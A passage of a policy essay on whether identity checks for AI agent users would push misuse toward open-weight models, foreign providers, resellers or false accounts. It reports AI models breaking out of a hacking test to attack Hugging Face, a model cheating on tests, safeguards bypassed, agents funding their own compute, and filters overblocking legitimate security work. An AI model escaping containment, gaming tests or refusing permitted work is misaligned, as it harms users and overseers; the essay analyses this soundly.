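The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that this covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Its new filter blocked the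 Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding.

This looks a lot like de-risking in banking, where a bank that can't tell which of its ten remittance firms is careless may drop all ten. Anthropic dropped its American customers because it couldn't tell which customers were American. Government-approved institutions got Mythos 5 back first, while hobbyists waited almost three weeks for Fable 5. Banks similarly tend to keep large customers that are worth checking carefully.

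However, the suspension is weak evidence for the first premise. A duty to check customers lets a provider serve those who pass, but no check by Anthropic could have made a foreign user acceptable without a licence. The government chose the group, and Anthropic had no time to build a way to tell its members from everyone else. A due-diligence law would probably give providers months to prepare. Banks are also often glad to be rid of the remittance firms they drop, whereas Anthropic protested on the first evening and worked to get its customers back.

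The case is also an argument for identity checks. If Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans, and fewer people would have lost access. But foreign users would still have lost access, and they would have had to submit identity documents first.

Anthropic's own precautions may be better evidence of how it behaves when it has a choice. On the morning of the order, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5 to keep out Chinese AI laboratories, but that Western researchers had complained most fiercely and the company had already made concessions. The restriction affected people it was not aimed at. Those quick concessions suggest that customers' anger can restrain an AI company more than it restrained banks, which cared little about losing small remittance firms.

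### Where Anthropic's users went

The only detailed figures on where users went during the suspension come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. The figures count tokens, the fragments of text that models process. GLM is a family of Chinese open-weight models from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

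| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The article's figures don't support much of a shift from Anthropic to GLM, although it concludes that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell about 5 per cent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the ban to 5.63 trillion at the end of the month. That was well above the roughly 4.6 trillion it had before Fable 5 came out. Many people who lost Fable 5 probably went back to Anthropic's older models. GLM had about 2.1 trillion tokens in the last week, far more than the 0.3 trillion Anthropic had lost, so most of GLM's traffic must have come from other companies' customers or from new use.

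Customers also had other reasons to choose GLM. Z.ai announced a new version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. Chinese models had been gaining share for months because they were cheap. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* cites a CNBC investigation that found they had at least 30 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic every week from 8 February. The weekly figures for GLM aren't fully reliable either. They show no GLM traffic in early June, while the article's daily figures show about 63 billion tokens a day for an older version, which would have been nearly 2 per cent of the total.

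OpenRouter's data also omit the moves that matter most to the argument about displacement. They don't include people who subscribe to an AI company directly or developers who download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines. The June figures are therefore good evidence against a rush from Anthropic to rival services on OpenRouter, but they don't show whether private use changed.

### Hugging Face's investigation

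A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use, moved legitimate work to its own machines because commercial models had refused to help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent broke into part of its systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a company server, stole credentials and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend.

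The investigators wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

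Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He said that defenders couldn't risk having their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models and he has long opposed restrictions on them, so he has an interest in describing the incident this way. The disclosure mentions blocked requests but no closed or flagged accounts.

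OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced. The models had broken out of the test environment and gone looking for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. Since the attacker was not a criminal whom some provider had turned away, the incident is no evidence of where dangerous customers go. It is strong evidence about defenders, because a legitimate user lost access to a service at a critical moment and moved the work to where no outside provider could see it.

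Safeguards that screen content caused this, not a duty to check identity. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so knowing the customer might have helped. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams greater access to its models, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. A company that vetted defenders in advance could accept material from them that it would block from unknown customers.

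Anthropic says the filters on Fable 5 have a deliberate "safety margin", so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would block many more harmless requests. When a request triggers the new filter, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Like banks, agent platforms have an incentive to be overcautious, because a missed attack could seriously harm the company, while a wrongly blocked request loses it only a little goodwill. They may therefore practise a milder form of de-risking than banks did, refusing whole categories of work but keeping the customer. This is much better for the hobbyist than losing her account, but it makes little difference to a security researcher whose whole job falls into a blocked category.

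### Who would lose access

The people most at risk of refusal under a duty would be those who have trouble passing an identity check and those whose harmless work looks dangerous. Anthropic does not accept temporary papers, so a refugee who has nothing else would fail its check. A person whose only current ID is on her phone would also fail, even if her government considers that ID valid.

Country restrictions also affect people who live elsewhere. Russia is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, for example, but a Russian developer may live in a country that is. When someone asked on OpenAI's forum whether a Russian ID would pass, other users could not give a firm answer. One user wrote in *Organization Verification Policy* that the checking service seemed to recognise Russian internal passports, and in effect suggested trying one. A failed try may use up an attempt.

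Small developers have fewer documents to show and less bargaining power than large companies. A freelancer may have no business registration, and if she keeps separate accounts for three clients, OpenAI's rules let her verify only one of those accounts. She also brings the provider too little revenue to justify an hour of a specialist's time. A large company with an account manager can get its problem to a person much sooner.

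Security researchers face a different obstacle, because their requests can look like attacks even when their identity is verified. A duty that let providers consider a customer's verified profession would help these researchers, but an unpaid one who finds flaws in her spare time may struggle to prove that she is a security researcher.

People who need anonymity might pass every check and still leave, which would be avoidance rather than refusal. A dissident may fear that a leak or a court order will connect her name to her work, and a company's promise to delete her passport photo may not reassure her. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that the 2024 proposal would be especially hard on people living under repressive governments. Most of them are not American, so the identity rules would certainly apply to them.

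There are no good estimates of how large each of these groups is, but there is no reason to think refugees, freelancers or Russians abroad mostly want AI agents for crime.

### What hosting companies said about the 2024 proposal

The Coalition's comments to the Commerce Department are the fullest statement of the industry's case. Most of its members are small or medium-sized companies that would have had to pay for the checks, so they had good reason to stress the costs. The Coalition objected that providers would have to check Americans too, and that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blogs and photo storage. The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, had in fact argued for a broad reading that included web hosting and domain name registration.

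The Coalition contrasted Commerce's figure of $39 with a survey in which each customer review cost banks between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The comparison is unfair to Commerce, because a review that takes at least a month has little in common with photographing a hobbyist's passport. The cost of setting up the system is a better objection. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. A cost of $1 million is 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $100 for one with 10,000, which is more than the hobbyist pays in a year. Small hosts might then leave the market or sell to larger ones, much as American deposits moved from small banks to large ones after 2012.

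The Coalition also expected foreign customers, particularly companies that did not want to reveal their owners, to switch to providers outside the United States. It cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers, and that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet the attackers' demand. But the committee had received no rigorous studies comparing the possible policies. This lack of evidence weakens the committee's prediction as well as the government's, but the Coalition used it only against the rule.

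An agency normally answers such comments in a final rule, but there isn't one, so the replies have to come from the proposal and its supporters. Records that help investigators trace attackers could be useful even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The proposed exemption for providers with approved programmes against abuse would reduce the burden, although the Coalition wanted clearer guidance on how to qualify. Egan and Heim's high threshold for checks would exempt hobbyists, but it would miss nearly everyone who runs an agent.

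The Coalition expected providers with enough money to "err on the side of caution" by demanding sensitive information from everyone, and to turn away people whose identity they could not verify. It did not predict that most providers would drop groups of customers. This fits what OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far, and it suggests that large AI companies would exclude people mainly through failed checks and blocked requests. A small host has more reason to behave like a bank. Its simplest way to avoid the cost of checking foreign customers would be to stop serving them, and if it couldn't work out who was foreign, it would have the same problem Anthropic had on 12 June.

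## Where refused or dangerous agent users could go

Suppose an AI company starts asking every customer for a passport. A shop owner who uses an agent to test her checkout page loses her account because her documents don't match. A thief who uses one to probe other people's checkout pages closes his account because he doesn't want the company to know his name. The third premise is that both can find an adequate substitute, and the fourth is that fewer people will be watching it.

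They have six main options, which the table compares with an ordinary account at a leading AI company.

| Substitute | Capability | Price | Reliability and convenience | Who could still see the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Some months behind the best closed models, and further behind on a small machine | Very high for the best models, low for small ones | The user sets everything up and fixes what breaks | No AI company, only the websites and services that the agent contacts |
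| The same model on a rented server | The same | About $28 an hour for a server that can run a leading model | Some setup, and the host can cut the user off | The host sees bills, connections and how hard the machine works, but usually not the content |
| A host that sells computing for cryptocurrency without identifying customers | The same, if the host has large enough machines | Varies, and subsidies keep some prices low | Little record of reliability, and little recourse if the host fails | The host sees roughly what an ordinary host sees, and a public ledger may show the payment without a name |
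| A provider in another country | Often some months behind | Often lower | As easy as the old account | The provider can read everything, but authorities in the user's country may not be able to get its records |
| A reseller | The best closed models | Set by the reseller | Service stops if the original provider bans the reseller's accounts | The reseller can usually read everything, and the original provider sees the requests but not who sent them |
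| A false or borrowed identity on a supervised platform | No loss | The normal price plus the cost of the disguise | The provider may ban the account at any time | The provider sees everything, under the wrong name |

These options overlap, since a reseller may be in another country, for example. Whichever option the thief chooses, his agent must still contact a shop's website to attack it, so the shop may notice the probing. But some options let him avoid a model provider that reads his agent's instructions and can stop the job early.

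### How far behind open-weight models are

The first two options are only as good as the models that people can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall gap on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found when a closed model, one available only through its developer's service, first publicly reached the same score on a broad index of tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

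Other measurements give a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a person would need. It finds that open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and concludes that either kind will do for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

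The largest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that used 17 sets of tests. Open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

An average also hides large differences between tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives Moonshot's scores for its new model. On a test of command-line work, the model scored 65.7 per cent, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. But on a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5 per cent, while a commercial rival scored 65.0. The shop owner might not notice the difference when her agent repairs one page, but she probably would if she asked it to rebuild the shop's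 software.

### The gap in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it stalled at step 11, about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier got. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

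In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

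Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was better at this kind of work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own. About five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could do this to a sophisticated standard, and had given it only to selected defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger, but Epoch AI's independent estimate is broadly consistent with its finding. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

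Z.ai's own figures look more impressive. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. But finding a known flaw is only one part of an attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests. That might be a serious drawback for a thief who wants to go unnoticed.

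Safeguards on an open-weight model are a small obstacle. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, so even strong ones would not last. The developer also cannot monitor these people's use, ban them or withdraw the model.

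A developer can still make a model less useful to attackers before releasing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity material from its training, but the model's score on the company's own attack-building test fell only modestly, from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. An attacker could also choose GLM-5.3 instead.

The evidence on other dangerous skills is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, but this doesn't measure how much its answers would help someone make a weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking results.

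### What it takes to run one

The program that directs an agent can run on a laptop, but a leading model is too large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is free to download, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer.

GLM-5.3 is smaller, with 753 billion parameters. In *GLM 5.3*, the server rental company Vultr recommends a machine with 1,440 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. At Vultr's starting price of $3.50 per chip-hour, a machine like this, with eight chips, would cost about $28 an hour, or roughly $20,000 for a month of continuous use. A criminal group could afford to rent one for a few days, but the hobbyist who pays $5 a month could afford only about 11 minutes.

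She could pay less by sharing such a server with other users, or by buying access to an open-weight model by the token from one of many companies. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens it generates. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Switching from a leading American company can therefore save money, but the company selling the tokens can usually read her requests, as her old provider could.

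For complete privacy, users have to run a model on their own machine, and unless they are rich, it will be a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a high-end home graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. Closed models have improved enormously since then. If that lag still holds, a private model on a home computer in December 2026 can do roughly what the best models could do in late 2025, including a good deal of programming.

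### Why a lag of months protects only some tasks

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, a user in December 2026 needs a closed model only for tasks that no model could do before June. Suppose a thief has 100 kinds of task he might give an agent, and closed models could do 80 of them by June and all 100 by December. If he leaves a supervised platform for an open-weight model in December, he loses the 20 newest. Open-weight models will be able to do those by the following June, though closed models will probably have gained new abilities by then. If the lag is ten months, as the private tests suggest, he loses more at first but still gets it back later.

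The lag therefore limits displacement most when an attack depends on the newest ability. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, hoping to give them a head start, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building attacks. An attacker who refused to register would have had no open-weight equivalent for about five months, and by then some of the flaws would have been repaired.

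Most misuse needs far less than the newest model. A thief could use last year's model to write convincing emails, try stolen passwords or test checkout pages for well-known faults. Some advanced attacks don't need the newest model either. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. It turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the model doesn't have to discover it. The attacker's advantage came from the delay before users received the update, and using a model several months behind the newest did not reduce it.

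Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that such tools are adequate for at least one serious attacker. But nobody has shown that the attackers had used a supervised platform before, or had left one to avoid a check, so the attack isn't evidence of displacement.

Legitimate users also gain from good substitutes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. So the shop owner would probably lose little capability if she could find a provider to run one of these models for her. The hard part would be finding the time and skill to set it up. The thief would lose about as much capability, but he may have more reason to make the effort.

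### Computing that agents can buy for themselves

Conway is the best-documented attempt to sell computing directly to agents. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, describes its Conway Cloud service as a marketplace for servers and access to models. Buyers pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and need no account, identity check or human registration. Conway also publishes a free template for an agent that has to earn enough to pay for its own computing. The agent tracks its balance, spends less when money is short and stops when it runs out.

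A due-diligence duty would be difficult to apply here because the customer is a piece of software. Somebody must have started the agent and given it money, but the seller never learns who. However, if the marketplace buys its model access from a large AI company, it is in effect a reseller, and that company can still read the requests, so the service may be less hidden than it sounds.

There is little evidence that agents buy much computing this way. Bankless gives no figures for Conway's customers or revenue, and says nobody has yet verified whether it works "at any meaningful scale".

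Better figures exist for larger networks that rent out computing power from many separate owners and use crypto tokens for payments and rewards. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, Wu (2026) found a wide gap between what these networks advertise and what people use. One network, io.net, lists 327,000 devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 of them (about 1 to 2 per cent) are active on a typical day. The larger figure includes old registrations, as well as fake devices that fraudsters created in 2024. Chutes, a leading part of the Bittensor network, pays its computing suppliers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers.

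Some of the demand is real. Bittensor as a whole earned $43 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $172 million a year at that rate. But Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's yearly revenue at more than $65 billion, nearly 400 times as much. Wu's figures also cover every kind of customer, so they can't show how much of the money came from agents or from people who wanted to avoid an identity check. The subsidies make the networks look busier than paying customers alone would, but while they last, they also let customers buy computing below cost.

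Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect this market to matter more in future. They warn that an agent with no human in charge might try to run itself on poorly monitored machines, and that strict limits on agents' access to ordinary payments could push them towards cryptocurrency. They think identity checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to apply evenly, so they would start by having AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. Someone who retrains an open-weight model could remove that refusal. Their warning is reasonable, but it is a prediction and doesn't show that agents have already moved to such machines or to cryptocurrency.

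For now, a patient user with technical skill could turn to computing power sold without identity checks. The shop owner seems to have little reason to do so, since she has nothing to hide and can buy the same models from an ordinary host.

### Providers abroad

A provider in another country is the easiest substitute for many people. The user only has to open a new account and change a setting in the software that directs the agent. A Russian developer refused by an American company could switch to a Chinese model this way, at a lower price and without having to run a server.

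The new provider can read everything the old one could, but it may do less about what it finds. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks. American rules also focus more on American companies' closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but so far apparently leaves out open ones.

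However, moving to a foreign provider doesn't necessarily make a user anonymous. Many Chinese AI services must verify who their users are, so someone who switches to one may only exchange one identity check for another. The move does change who can get the records. A thief may be glad if police in his own country can't easily obtain them, while a business with trade secrets may worry about who else can. Whether the activity has moved out of sight therefore depends on who the legislature wants to be able to see it.

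### Staying under another name

A user who needs the best closed models can't replace them with an open-weight one, so he may stay and disguise himself. Anthropic disclosed two sets of such campaigns in 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for "distillation", which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

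The second disclosure was a letter to two senators, dated 10 June. In it, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

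Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so it had already refused these customers as a group. They got access through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and made the distillation requests harder to detect by mixing them with requests from unrelated customers.

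The Alibaba accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A developer with a busy agent could easily produce that many, so one account alone would have looked ordinary. Anthropic says it detected the February campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as the same type of request arriving tens of thousands of times, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax, which moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

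These cases are evidence against the fourth premise. Anthropic had the wrong names for the disguised users, but it could still read their requests, and behavioural monitoring eventually led it to the people behind them. If they had been running an open-weight model on their own servers, Anthropic would have seen nothing. But Anthropic can only report the campaigns it detected. A thief with one false account sends too few requests to form this kind of pattern and may never be caught unless the requests themselves look criminal.

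The Chinese companies also had an unusual reason to stay, because they wanted Claude's own answers, which no other model could supply. The thief only needs a model that can find a fault in a checkout page. The campaigns therefore show what determined users will do without an adequate substitute, which most criminals have.

The campaigns also don't show that serious identity checks fail. Desai (2026), in *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset*, says that Anthropic accepted all 24,000 accounts in the first set of campaigns "without challenge". Desai runs a company that sells identity checks, but Anthropic's own statements also suggest that its checks had been weak in places. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has since strengthened verification there. Requiring a passport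 and a selfie for each account would make it much more expensive to set up 25,000 of them. It would do less to stop a thief who needs only one account and can pay somebody to lend him a real identity. Evaluations in early 2025 found that AI agents struggled to pass identity checks by themselves, though much more capable models have come out since.

Stopping these campaigns could also make the other substitutes worse. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused, now makes the best open-weight model, and Anthropic says that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they have extracted from American models. If that is true, an identity duty that made copying harder would leave open-weight models further behind, and users who left supervised platforms would give up more capability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, which would also justify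 the export controls it supports. Nobody outside these companies can easily tell how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi models came from Claude.

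## When moving activity elsewhere makes the harm worse

A thief who leaves a supervised platform may do more damage afterwards, because nobody can cut off his access, or less, because his new tools are worse. The fifth premise is that pushing activity out of sight adds more harm than a due-diligence duty prevents. Whether this is true depends on what each departing user does next and on how many others give up or stay on the platform.

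### Four meanings of "out of sight"

People who warn that a duty will push activity out of sight may have any of four losses in mind:

- detection: nobody notices the harmful act, or not in time;
- identification: somebody notices the act but cannot tell who is behind it;
- power to stop it: nobody who notices can interrupt it;
- evidence: no usable records survive for investigators, courts or victims.

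A platform can detect and stop misuse without knowing any names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic tracks the hackers under its own labels, such as GTG-20006 for a group it links to Russian espionage. The report gives one operator's online handle but no legal name, and Anthropic was still able to disrupt the group's work.

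By the time GTG-20006 was detected, however, it had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the secret code that lets a customer's software use an AI model and identifies which customer to bill. They used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A passport check on that account would have identified a victim rather than the criminals.

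Knowing customers' names matters more for investigating an incident than for stopping it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several jobs that a computing host could do for a regulator. The host could keep records linking customers to their use of its machines, which would help investigators trace an incident. It could also enforce rules by restricting or cutting off a customer, or by disabling an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm. The host could disable such a system without knowing who released it, but police would need the records to find that person.

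A thief who moves to his own machine denies all four to every provider, while one who moves to a provider abroad may deny only the name and the evidence to police at home.

American police found sex trafficking harder to investigate after websites for commercial sex moved overseas. In April 2018, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest such site. Five days later, a new law made it a crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) reports that many rival sites then moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had "significantly decreased". Agents had known Backpage well, and it had generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign sites may ignore such requests, and a formal request through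 another government can take months or years.

Backpage was not a carefully supervised platform, and federal prosecutors charged the people who ran it, but investigators still lost something useful when it closed. The case is good evidence that displacement can damage investigations, though it does not show that trafficking or total harm increased. GAO could not separate the effect of the seizure from that of the law, and both were much harsher than an identity check.

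### A condition for the duty to help

To compare total harm with and without a duty, let h0 be the average harm that each dangerous user does without it. Under the duty, a share d of these users give up and a share s move elsewhere. Those who stay do an average harm of h1 each, and those who move do hu each. The duty reduces harm from misuse if

h0 > (1 − d − s) × h1 + s × hu

Suppose a dangerous user would do 15 units of harm without monitoring, and a platform's monitoring already prevents a third of it, so h0 is 10. With identity checks added, each user who stays does 6 units. Those who move escape the monitoring and do the full 15. If 20 per cent give up and 30 per cent move, the half who stay contribute 0.5 × 6 = 3 and those who move contribute 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. The total of 7.5 is below 10, so the duty reduces harm in this example.

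| Invented case | Give up (d) | Move (s) | Harm per mover (hu) | Average harm under the duty | Compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some users move | 20% | 30% | 15 | 7.5 | Better |
| Most users move | 10% | 60% | 15 | 10.8 | Worse |
| Most move and have weaker tools | 10% | 60% | 8 | 6.6 | Better |

In the last case, the duty still helps even though more than half of the dangerous users have escaped supervision, because they do less harm unwatched with poor tools than they did before with good ones. The gap between substitutes and the best models therefore matters as much as the number of people who switch.

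Rearranging the condition gives the harm per mover at which the duty stops helping. With 30 per cent moving, this threshold is (10 − 3) ÷ 0.3, or about 23. With 60 per cent moving, it is (10 − 1.8) ÷ 0.6, or about 14. A legislature that expects few people to move can therefore tolerate a large increase in the harm each mover does, but one that expects most to move can't.

These figures leave out the harm to honest users who lose access. Suppose there are 1,000 honest users for every dangerous one, and 1 per cent of the honest users lose their accounts. If each of those ten people loses 0.3 on the same scale, exclusion adds 3 units of harm per dangerous user. In the first case the duty prevents only 2.5, so it would do more harm than good despite reducing misuse. If each loss were 0.1, exclusion would add only 1 unit and the duty would still be worthwhile. Putting a freelancer's lost contract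 and a fraud victim's lost savings on one scale is a political judgement, so it is better to report the two totals separately.

### When a few skilled users do most of the harm

Averages can mislead if the users who move differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 dangerous users do 1,000 units of harm in total, so the average is again 10, but 90 are amateurs who do 2 each and 10 are skilled attackers who do 82 each. Under the duty, 20 per cent give up and 30 per cent move, as in the favourable case above, but this time all the skilled attackers move. As before, those who stay do 40 per cent less harm and those who move do 50 per cent more.

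| Group | Users | Harm each without the duty | Harm each under the duty | Total under the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs who give up | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Amateurs who stay | 50 | 2 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Amateurs who move | 20 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Skilled attackers, who all move | 10 | 82 | 123 | 1,230 |

Total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,350. The condition still gives the right answer, but only if hu is the average for the people who actually move, which is 43 here instead of 15. Someone who counted only users would report that the duty had deterred a fifth of the dangerous ones and kept half of them under supervision, but would miss the rise in harm. The duty would reduce total harm in this example only if moving raised a skilled attacker's harm by less than about 7 per cent, to under 88.

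The attack-for-hire market shows some of this pattern. After the first round of seizures, the remaining visitors seem to have been fewer and more committed. The second round cut traffic by 70 per cent at the services that had come back, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that seizures may drive out only the operators least attached to the business, which would fit with the survival of the two largest services.

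It is less clear that the most dangerous users of AI agents would be the first to leave. GTG-20006 kept using Claude even though it could have run an open-weight model, perhaps because Claude was better or more convenient. But skilled attackers who had already left would not appear in Anthropic's report.

AI may also be making skill less important. According to Anthropic, lone operators now sustain attacks on many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier, and it is now hard to tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it. If so, amateurs can do a great deal of harm, and a duty that deters them prevents more harm than in the example. But an amateur could also ask an AI model to help him set up an unsupervised model.

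### How often crime moves

Criminologists have spent more than 30 years testing whether crime prevented in one place turns up in another. One review examined 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier, such as securing buildings. It found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the tests that looked for it. In 27 per cent, crime also fell among people or places that the measure had not covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A closer analysis of the 13 studies with enough data suggested that when crime did move, only part of it moved.

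Research on policing has found similar results. When police concentrated on small, high-crime areas, nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. A later review of 43 studies of larger areas also found that displacement was not common.

The usual explanation is that offending somewhere new takes effort and local knowledge. In one set of interviews, only 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. When police cracked down on street prostitution in a London park, women who had worked there told researchers they had stopped because the next suitable area was too far away.

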